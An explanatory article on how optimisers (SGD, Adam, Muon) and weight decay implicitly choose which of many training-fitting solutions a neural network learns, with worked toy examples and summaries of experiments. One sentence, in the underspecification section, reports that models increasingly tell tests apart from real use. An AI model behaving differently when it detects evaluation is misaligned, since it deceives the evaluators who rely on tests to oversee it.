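# Implicit bias of SGD and weight decay, and regularisers that favour the intended solution

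## Several solutions can fit the same training data

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others when several fit the training data equally well. It matters for neural networks because modern networks are so large that they can usually fit their training examples in many ways. Two networks that agree on every training example can still give different answers to a new input, so a good fit doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. To favour that behaviour, developers can choose a training procedure that tends towards it or add a regulariser, which is anything put into training to favour some solutions over others.

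### How a network trains

A neural network maps inputs to outputs, for instance a photograph to one of ten labels. Its outputs depend on a long list of numbers called the weights, w. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss L(w), a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. A loss near zero means the network gets those examples right.

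The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its slope lowers the loss, and that is the basic step of training:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a noisy estimate of the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, often a hundred or so. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the batches, so changing the seed gives a different run on the same data.

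Weight decay adds a small shrinkage to each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Here λ sets the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, ordinary values for an image network, each step removes 0.005% of every weight. At that rate, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves in about 14,000 steps.

The loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a position and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground. This picture is only a rough guide, because the real landscape has as many dimensions as the network has weights, often millions or more. Training moves downhill. A basin is a connected region of low ground around a solution, and the solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

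A solution here is a setting of the weights that fits the training data, together with the rule it computes on all inputs. The intended solution is the one that behaves as the designers wanted on new inputs. A rival solution fits the training data about as well but behaves differently on other inputs.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Even a linear model with two weights and one training example can have many solutions. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the training input is (1, 2) and the correct answer is 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 give zero loss, so the solutions form a line. The weights (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) all fit the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) they give predictions of 1, 0 and 0.2.

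Training that starts from zero and takes small steps finds (0.2, 0.4), as follows from a general result that Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Every gradient in this problem is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through zero in that direction. This line meets the line of solutions at a single point, which is the solution with the smallest weights. The loss contains no term for small weights, so the preference comes from the training procedure and its starting point.

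A designer could also have asked for small weights openly, by adding a penalty R(w) to the loss. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, write the resulting step as

w ← w − η∇(L + R)(w)

A regulariser R is explicit when somebody chooses it and adds it to the loss. With plain SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding an R equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Early stopping, small batches and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) can affect the weights as if the loss included some R, although nobody added one. Rudoler and colleagues estimate this implicit R by measuring how far the actual training steps deviate from the gradient of the loss. In the two-weight example, the solution under an explicit penalty on squared weights approaches the same point as the implicit solution, (0.2, 0.4), as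 the penalty shrinks towards zero.

Zhao warns that an implicit preference need not be a good one. If the designers of the toy model knew that only x₂ matters, they intended the solution (0, 0.5), which gradient descent starting from zero never reaches.

### How open the choice is

The classic demonstration in real networks comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with no explicit regulariser, the same network scored about 86% on the test images. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights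 can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each.

The finding that networks can fit random labels contradicted a standard explanation of why they work on new data, which was that they are too limited to memorise. A network that can fit any labelling could also label every training image correctly and all other images arbitrarily. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, as a matter of logic, functions that do this always exist. The classical remedy was to restrict the learner to a class of functions too small to contain most of them, but the random-label result showed that ordinary networks have no such restriction.

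*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) shows that the starting point can determine which solution SGD reaches. Liu and colleagues trained an image network on randomly labelled copies of the CIFAR10 images, then used those weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the true labels. The network reached 100% training accuracy, as it did from a fresh random start, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, against 84.8% from the random start. It had also moved much less, 0.21 against 0.95 on a relative scale of distance, as if SGD had changed the bad solution just enough to fit the labels. Adding two regularisers, a penalty on squared weights and random cropping and flipping of the training images, almost closed the gap in test accuracy, at 94.2% against 94.7%.

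Ordinary training runs can also reach different solutions. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model in six separate runs, each on the same 460 hours of clean recordings. The runs started from identical weights and differed only in their seed, which mainly determines the order of the data. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different speech dataset, they spread over 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the first test did worst. Training on a larger and more varied dataset reduced the differences between seeds on most of the fairness measures, but did not remove them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues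 (2020) gave this phenomenon its usual name, underspecification, meaning that the training task does not fully determine the model.

Users of general-purpose AI systems will give them inputs that no tester thought of. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance that these systems are safe, because two networks with equal training performance may work differently inside and behave differently later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing is getting harder, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

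### The bracket task

Speech is an awkward place to study the choice between solutions, since nobody can write down the rules that the six recognisers follow. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task where the rules fit on one line each. A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a string of round brackets and answers True or False. Two rules would serve:

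- **Equal-count:** the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nested:** the brackets also pair off properly, as they must in a formula or a computer program.

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Equal-count requires o(n) = c(n). Nested requires both this and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so no closing bracket appears before its matching opening bracket.

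| String | Equal-count | Nested | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `(()(` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the final test |

The rules disagree only on strings in the third row, because a nested string cannot have unequal counts. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of training. Their training set had 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 brackets, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither, and they trained each model on it for five passes. A model could get a perfect score on this set with either rule. To see which rule each model had learned, they tested it on 1,000 strings with equal counts in an improper order. A model that follows the equal-count rule answers True to all of them, while one that follows the nested rule answers False.

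They trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts that relate one symbol to another), the weight decay and the seeds. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the 1,000 strings that separate the rules:

- 66 models followed equal-count without exception.
- 28 models gave the nested answer at least 90% of the time, but only three of them did so every time.
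- 18 models followed a rule that nobody had designed, answering True if the first symbol was an opening bracket and False otherwise.
- The other 158 fell somewhere in between.

By Li and colleagues' own measure, 53% of the models settled within 20 percentage points of one of the two designed rules and stayed there. They describe this as clustering around systematic rules and take it as support for the view that rule-following is all or nothing. The models do cluster, but the figure suggests that rule-following is less clear-cut than that, and many networks end up with something messier than a rule one could write down.

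Chance plays a large part in which solution a model learns. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could change a model's answers on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points, though in most cases the change was much smaller.

Li and colleagues also found this pattern outside brackets, in 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences these were always the same word. On sentences where they differ, some models moved the first auxiliary and others moved the main clause's.

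### What it takes to steer

The intended bracket rule depends on what the designers need. Software that checks computer code needs the nested rule, because a model that had learned the equal-count rule would accept `())(` as valid. But nothing in the 200,000 training strings indicates which rule is intended, so the designers have to supply that information some other way.

Designers first name the intended solution and the other solutions that could fit the same training data. They then find out which of these their training procedure favours, using several runs because the result can vary with the random seed. If it favours an unintended solution, they shift that preference. In the bracket task, weight decay and the number of layers both affect which solution training is likely to find, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, shifted the odds by altering the mix of training strings.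 Finally, the designers check the result on inputs where the solutions disagree.

With brackets, that final check is easy because anyone can generate a thousand strings on which the two rules disagree. Identifying the rival rules was harder. Li and colleagues designed their task around two rules but found 18 models following a third. That rule would mislabel half of the negative training strings, so the models could not have been using it on familiar strings, which they classified correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. The designers of a language model have no such short list of rules to start from, and their tests will not cover any rule they fail to identify.

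## Choosing an optimiser: what gradient descent, Adam and Muon favour

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Gradient descent and SGD subtract a multiple of the gradient. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, and it and its variants are popular for training large language models. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the step for a whole matrix of weights. Engineers mostly choose between them based on speed, but two optimisers can also reach different solutions from the same data and starting weights. The earlier model with two weights shows this.

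### One training example, three solutions

The model again predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training input is (1, 2), and the correct answer is now 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 give zero loss. Training starts from zero and takes very small steps. Because the second input number is twice the first, the loss is always twice as steep in w₂ as in w₁, and three update rules use that fact differently:

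- **Gradient descent** moves each weight in proportion to its slope. The second weight grows twice as fast as the first, and training ends at (1, 2).
- **Sign descent** keeps only the sign of each slope. Both weights grow at the same rate and end at (5/3, 5/3).
- **Coordinate descent** changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The first weight never moves, and training ends at (0, 2.5).

On the new input (1, 0), the three solutions predict 1, 1.67 and 0. Each of them is the smallest solution under one way of measuring size:

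| Update rule | Final weights | Straight-line length (ℓ₂) | Largest weight (ℓ∞) | Sum of weights (ℓ₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | **2.24** | 2 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | **1.67** | 3.33 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

These measures of size ignore minus signs and are called norms. All three rules are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss most for its size, and they differ only in the norm that measures the step. If the norm is the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the full amount allowed, which gives sign descent. If the norm is the total change across all weights, the best step changes only the weight along which the loss is steepest.

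If only x₂ matters, coordinate descent finds the intended solution and gradient descent again does not. If both inputs matter equally, sign descent finds it.

For gradient descent, the pattern extends to any linear model with a squared loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that when training reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the starting point in straight-line distance. Step size and batch size don't change this, and neither does momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) if training starts from zero.

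For other norms, the pattern can break with just two training examples. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent on two examples with a norm between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and it missed the smallest solution even with vanishingly small steps. With larger steps, the endpoint depended on the step size. This problem doesn't appear with a single training example, because the slopes keep the same proportions throughout training.

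### In classification, the margin decides

A classifier usually trains on a loss that never reaches zero, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps falling as z, the model's score in favour of the correct class, grows. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, training can always lower the loss by enlarging the weights. The weight vector can therefore grow without limit, but the predicted class depends only on its direction.

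Suppose that some straight boundary separates the two classes in the training data. There are then many such boundaries, and the margin of each is its distance from the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin. Writing the two classes as yₙ = +1 and −1, that direction is the solution of

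minimise ‖w‖² subject to yₙ(w · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example n

so once again training finds a smallest solution. The theorem holds from any starting point, given a small enough constant learning rate and a loss with an exponential tail like the logistic one.

An example with score z contributes a gradient of size about e⁻ᶻ, so an example with a score of 10 affects the weights about 150 times as much as one with a score of 15. If the weights double, the scores become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the weights keep growing, eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence its direction.

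The direction converges very slowly. Its error shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Halving the error in direction means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million, and over that stretch the loss falls a thousandfold. The boundary can therefore keep moving long after the model classifies every training example correctly, and a run of ordinary length may stop well short of the theoretical limit.

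With an exponential loss, the pattern that broke for squared loss holds for every norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent with small enough steps reaches the largest margin in its own norm, whatever the starting point. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that the resulting linear classifier is also the one most robust to changes in the input, where the optimiser determines how the size of a change is measured. For gradient descent, the measure is straight-line distance. For sign descent it is the total size of the changes across all the input numbers, and for coordinate descent it is the largest change to any one of them.

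### Adam and Muon

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient. Its step is

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays near some value g, then m is about g and √v is about |g|, so the step is close to ±η whatever the size of g. Adam therefore resembles sign descent.

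Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that, for linear models on separable data with any number of classes, Adam maximises the same margin as sign descent. They assumed a learning rate that decays towards zero, an initial gradient with no zero entries, and ε = 0. In their experiments with nonzero ε, the weights first moved towards the solution that maximises sign descent's margin, then turned towards gradient descent's once the gradients became small compared with ε. Fan and colleagues consider that second phase too late to matter in practice.

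The solution Adam favours also depends on the network's depth and how the learning rate changes. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied an idealised Adam (smooth in time, with ε = 0 and the whole training set in every gradient) on networks of L layers, with a learning rate that changes over time as tᵅ. If the rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), Adam still favours the sign-descent margin. For a ten-layer network, that means faster than t^(−0.9), which is a steep decay. If α is between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2, the same holds under an extra condition on the gradients. Larger values of α include a constant learning rate in any network of more than two layers. For these, Gronich and Vardi proved that no convex regulariser, except a trivial one, accounts for the solution Adam reaches in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations between them.

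The cause is Adam's average of squared gradients. With a fast enough learning rate, the gradients shrink about as quickly as old ones fade from the average, so the relative scaling of the weights settles at values that depend on the training path. Adam then maximises a version of gradient descent's margin in which each weight counts by a different amount, and those amounts differ between runs. In the smallest networks of this kind, Gronich and Vardi could vary the final direction continuously on a fixed dataset by changing only the starting weights.

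Muon works on matrices. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Idealised Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, much as sign descent replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with 1 or −1. Fan and colleagues proved that this kind of descent maximises the margin measured by the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value.

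In the long run, the version of Muon used in practice behaves differently from the exact one. Computing singular values exactly is slow, so the standard version divides the gradient G by its length ‖G‖ plus a constant ε = 10⁻⁷, and then applies five rounds of a polynomial that pushes the singular values towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for linear classifiers on separable data, this version ends at the same margin as gradient descent. Once ‖G‖ is far below ε, the division gives roughly G/ε, whose singular values are so small that each round of the polynomial multiplies them by 3.44. Five rounds multiply every singular value by about 485 and leave their ratios unchanged, so the step is a multiple of the gradient.

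When the only training example is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, idealised Muon favours weights in the ratio 1:1, while gradient descent and practical Muon end at 2:1. Setting ε to zero doesn't restore the ideal behaviour, because five rounds can then lead to a direction that maximises neither margin. Wu and colleagues restored it by letting the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of the training time, though for the standard polynomial they also had to adjust ε during training.

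So a constant that engineers add for numerical safety can determine the limit of training, though a run may not get near that limit. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026), small networks trained on 500 images with Adam or Muon reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 iterations, while SGD needed a million. Runs like these might get near the limit. But a language model's loss on varied text stays well above zero, so the limit theorems have little direct bearing on it.

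### Step size and batch noise

Many of these theorems assume very small steps, but engineers take the largest steps that training will tolerate. A standard way to study the difference is to ask which smooth path the actual steps follow. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent follows the path dw/dt = −∇L. A real step of size η lands slightly off it. Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2021) that the steps stay closer to the smooth path of a modified loss:

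L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The derivation is short. Let the modified loss be L + ηR, with R still unknown, and follow its smooth path for a time η. Up to terms in η³, the weights arrive at

w − η∇L − η²∇R + (η²/2)H∇L

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Gradient descent arrives at w − η∇L. The two agree if ∇R = ½H∇L, and since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, R must be ¼‖∇L‖². A quick check with L = w²/2, w = 1 and η = 0.1 gives 0.9 for the real step, 0.9048 for the smooth path of L, and 0.9003 for the smooth path of the modified loss.

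Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended this to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). When SGD passes once through m batches with losses L₁ to Lₘ, its average path over random orderings follows

L + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇Lₖ‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

The last term is the contribution of batch noise. It penalises weights at which the batches disagree about which way to go.

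Both penalties are zero wherever the network fits every example exactly, so they can't directly favour one perfect solution over another. They act by changing the path training takes to reach one. In a linear model with squared loss, this doesn't change the endpoint, because H∇L is a combination of the training inputs, which is why Gunasekar and colleagues found no effect of step size or batch size. In a deep network, the changed path can lead to a different basin.

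Researchers have long disputed how much batch noise matters in practice. They had often seen networks trained on small random batches do better on new data than networks trained on the full set at each step (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, 2025), and many thought the noise kept training out of sharp basins. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues weakened that case in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). They trained image networks on CIFAR10 using the full training set at each step, and matched SGD's test accuracy after adjusting the training schedule and adding explicit regularisation.

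That result shows that good test accuracy doesn't require noise, but noise could still change what the network learns, and for Muon it seems to. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies linear networks that have several features to learn, some stronger than others. Gradient descent learns the strong features first. Muon on the full training set learns all the features in parallel, because setting all the singular values to 1 discards the information about strength.

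Noise restores that information. For example, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both have the sign +1 without noise. With random noise of standard deviation 1 added, the first is positive about 54% of the time and the second about 58%. Their average signs are then roughly 0.08 and 0.16, so the second gradient again moves its weight twice as fast on average. In vision transformers and language models, Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches led Muon to internal representations spread over fewer directions, as their theory suggests.

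In their model, the same noise leaves gradient descent unchanged on average. The effect of batch size therefore depends on the optimiser, and an experiment with SGD can't show how batch size affects Muon.

### Networks that fit the same data and learn different rules

The theory so far concerns weights, but designers care more about which input features a network uses. Several experiments compare optimisers on this.

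Networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is known as simplicity bias. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that Adam is less prone to it. They analysed a small network on a task with two useful input features, where the best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only one of the features. Sign descent, which is Adam without the running averages, learned a bent boundary that used both.

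They then gave networks a misleading shortcut. In one experiment the images were handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner, red for the digit 0 and green for 1 and 2. A network could classify by colour or by shape. On test images with the colours swapped, the SGD network scored 66.6% and the Adam network 86%.

A harder test used pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched it 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by label and by whether the halves agreed, and reported accuracy on the worst group:

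| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam did better on every measure, but neither network would be acceptable as a vehicle classifier. The last row shows that both had learned a good deal about the vehicles but made little use of it. In another experiment, on artificial data, the two optimisers reached comparable training loss, but test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD.

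Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, give good reason not to conclude that Adam is the optimiser to choose for the intended solution. They trained a network with one hidden layer on artificial tasks whose rules they had written, using Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum. They chose learning rates and stopping points on validation data, and repeated each comparison with three seeds.

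In one task the correct answer was the majority vote of 17 weak signals. A single strong cue agreed with that answer about 90% of the time in training but half the time in testing. When the cue was wrong, models trained with SGD were right 35.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for Adam and 24.7% for Muon. The models had mostly learned the cue, especially those trained with Muon.

In a second task, the label depended on a pair of signals, and the pair was different in each of three situations, which made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. A weaker cue agreed with the label about 65% of the time in training. This time Muon was the most accurate when the cue was wrong, at 83.4%, and Adam the least, at 72.3%. Muon also beat SGD by 12 percentage points in the rarest situation, but by only about 1 point overall.

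The inputs contained thousands of irrelevant numbers, and Muon lost its lead to Adam when Zhang and Liu repeated the training with the weights on this background noise frozen at their starting values. With the rule and data unchanged, accuracy on the rarest situation rose from 55.6% to 84.9% for SGD, from 56.0% to 88.6% for Adam and from 67.6% to 84.4% for Muon. In another task with heavy irrelevant input, none of 20 optimiser settings did better than guessing on the hardest examples. Freezing the irrelevant weights during training raised accuracy to about 70% for all three main optimisers, whereas blanking out those inputs after training had no effect.

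Optimisers also train at different speeds, so two networks may differ only because one is further along. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared training runs at equal training loss. This removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but not the effect of Adam's rescaling, which the paper tested by varying how strongly v enters the step. On an image dataset, stronger rescaling lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. The paper measured losses and how updates divide among the weights, so its results are more evidence that rescaling changes the course of training than that it changes the rule the network learns.

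*Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026), a finance study, most clearly separates the optimiser's effect from chance. It used SGD, Adam and Muon to train four types of network to forecast how much S&P 500 stock prices would fluctuate the next day, with 13 runs for each combination of network and optimiser. On 564,795 held-out observations, 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations showed no statistically significant difference in error.

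Cortesi and colleagues retrained the networks so that each pair of optimisers shared the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with the same optimiser did. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical error, while the errors differed in size by less than 0.7%. One type of network relied mainly on recent days when trained with Adam, but gave more weight to the middle of its 100-day history when trained with Muon. Investors who ranked stocks by these forecasts would have made noticeably different numbers of trades depending on the optimiser, for similar risk-adjusted returns.

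The study has two limitations. It tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser, so it compares each optimiser together with its settings. The task is also so noisy that a simple linear model had the lowest error, which leaves unusual room for the networks to disagree. Still, an engineer looking only at error scores would have thought most of these networks interchangeable.

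### Designing an optimiser for a purpose

Pascanu and colleagues suggest designing optimisers to favour solutions with particular properties, such as sparse weights or resistance to forgetting. They think the field has judged optimisers too much by speed, a habit from convex problems, where the loss has no separate basins and speed is most of what matters. In a neural network, the optimiser also affects which solutions training can reach. Designing optimisers this way is most useful to people fine-tuning an existing model, who can't easily change its architecture but can choose how to train it further.

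Their main example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. SGD and Adam treat each weight separately, so if several weights could each correct an error, they all move and together overshoot. Pascanu and colleagues argue that this unnecessary movement disturbs what the network has already learned. The optimiser Shampoo also estimates how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others, which should reduce the unnecessary movement.

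In one experiment, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. After the last one, networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across all three versions. Their internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions than those from SGD or AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step), even when the networks started from the same weights. In a related test, the network learned the digits two at a time. Accuracy on the early pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

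Pascanu and colleagues present these examples more as thought experiments than as a method, which seems right. Anyone can measure whether a model retains old skills, and a plausible mechanism links retention to the update rule. Nobody has an equivalent mechanism for a property such as following the nested bracket rule.

### Why one regulariser can't stand in for the optimiser

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) proves that no reasonable regulariser chosen before seeing the problem can describe what SGD does, even when every training loss is convex. Designers therefore can't learn everything that SGD favours by inspecting a single regulariser. The paper starts with a smooth function that has a flat region of equally good solutions, shows that gradient descent doesn't end at the one nearest its starting point, and builds the broader result from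 there.

Dauber and colleagues also considered regularisers R that depend on the data. When the number of weights is about the same as the number of examples, they still ruled out any R that singles out one best solution. In another construction, many solutions tie on both training loss and penalty, and SGD arrives at an arbitrary one of them. The set of tied solutions is so large that belonging to it guarantees nothing about performance on new data. Yet SGD provably does well on new data in such problems, so its success must have some other explanation. These problems were built to defeat regularisers, so they don't show that SGD is as hard to summarise on ordinary data, but they do mean that any such summary has to be justified for each problem.

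The solution an optimiser reaches also depends on the starting weights. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2). From (3, 0) it ends at (3.4, 0.8), the nearest solution to that starting point, and the prediction on (1, 0) is 3.4 instead of 1.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much of this dependence remains in real image networks. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR10 with random starting weights at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread. With Adam, AdamW and Muon under the same conditions, the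 spread was only 4 to 5 points.

SGD looks better when other training settings change. With batches of 16, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the spread from 22.8 points to 4.5. A learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty on squared weights cut it to 0.3. With a standard well-tuned recipe that included momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the spread disappeared and test accuracy reached 94.2%.

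Das and colleagues explain this by how much regularisation, implicit or explicit, a run accumulates. For SGD with learning rate η and batch size b, the implicit part grows with the sum of η²/b over all steps, while the effect of a penalty of strength λ grows with the sum of λη. Training about 17 times as long multiplies the first sum by about 17, but a learning rate ten times higher multiplies it by 100 in the same number of steps. This fits the finding that training longer had so little effect on its own.

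Das and colleagues found a small spread in Adam's test accuracy when they varied the scale of the starting weights. This is consistent with Gronich and Vardi's proof that Adam's endpoint can depend on the starting weights, because networks with equal accuracy on familiar images can still follow different rules.

### What an engineer can predict

For a linear model, an engineer who knows the optimiser, the loss and the starting point can often work out the solution in advance. For a deep network, the theorems give at best a property of the weights, such as a large margin in some norm, and there is no general way to work out from that property which rule the network follows. None of them shows whether a transformer needs smaller weights for the nested bracket rule or for the equal-count rule.

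Experiments support some rough predictions. Where a simple shortcut competes with a more complex feature, a network trained with Adam will probably rely on the shortcut somewhat less than one trained with SGD, though Zhang and Liu's tasks show how easily the ranking changes. SGD with a low learning rate and no weight decay is likely to leave a network dependent on the scale of its starting weights. We can be much more confident that changing the optimiser will alter some answers on unfamiliar inputs, even if the test score stays the same. Changing the learning-rate schedule or batch size may do so too. After any of these changes, a team should repeat its behavioural tests with several seeds, as it would for a new model.

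A team can also use this sensitivity by training two networks from the same starting weights with different optimisers and comparing their outputs on unlabelled inputs. Where the networks disagree, the training data probably have not determined the answer, so those inputs are good candidates for a person to label. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data have determined the answer, because in Zhang and Liu's vote task the networks trained with all three optimisers learned to follow the same misleading cue.

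## Setting weight decay

Whichever optimiser they use, most training recipes also shrink the weights a little at every step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The weight decay coefficient λ sets how strongly training favours small weights. This makes the network more likely to learn some rules than others. Which rules those are depends on the optimiser, the data and the architecture, so the same λ can push two networks towards different rules.

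### L2 penalties and AdamW

With plain SGD, this shrinkage is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, because the penalty adds λw to the gradient.

With Adam the two come apart, because Adam also divides the penalty's share of each gradient by √v, the typical size of that gradient. Take two weights of equal size, one with gradients of around 1 and the other with gradients of around 0.01. If the penalty is small compared with both gradients, it pulls on the second weight about 100 times as hard as on the first. Loshchilov and Hutter described this problem in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) and proposed AdamW, which keeps the penalty out of m and v and shrinks the weights separately:

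w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m / (√v + ε)

Every weight now loses the same fraction per step. AdamW has since become the standard optimiser for pretraining language models.

For some years nobody knew what AdamW minimises, since it isn't the loss plus a squared penalty. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges when every step uses the full dataset, it ends at a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum of the original loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in magnitude. If the loss is convex, that point is the true minimum under this bound. The bound is 1/λ because Adam moves a weight by at most about η per step while decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|, and the two balance when |w| reaches 1/λ. The theorem requires a learning rate that never rises and whose sum over all steps is infinite. It also requires v to average over at least as long a stretch of training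 as m, and Xie and Li give a counterexample in which v averages over a shorter one.

The two-weight model shows the difference. Its training input is (1, 2), the correct answer is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. With λ = 1, gradient descent with weight decay ends at about (0.83, 1.67), which is the solution (1, 2) scaled down. Under AdamW, neither weight can exceed 1, so training ends at (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, a common value for language models, the bound is 10. A long stretch of the zero-loss line lies within that bound, and the theorem allows AdamW to end anywhere on that stretch.

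### How the architecture changes the preference

Weight decay acts on weights, and the architecture determines what that means for the function. Suppose the output depends on two weights a and b only through their product c = ab. Many pairs give the same c, and decay favours the cheapest. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative,

(a² + b²)/2 ≥ |ab| = |c|

with equality when a and b have the same size. A squared penalty on the factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product.

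The two penalties differ most near zero. The slope of c²/2 shrinks with c, so a squared penalty makes coefficients small but rarely removes them. The slope of |c| keeps a magnitude of 1 however small c gets, so a coefficient that reduces the loss too little goes to exactly zero. Penalties like |c| therefore favour sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

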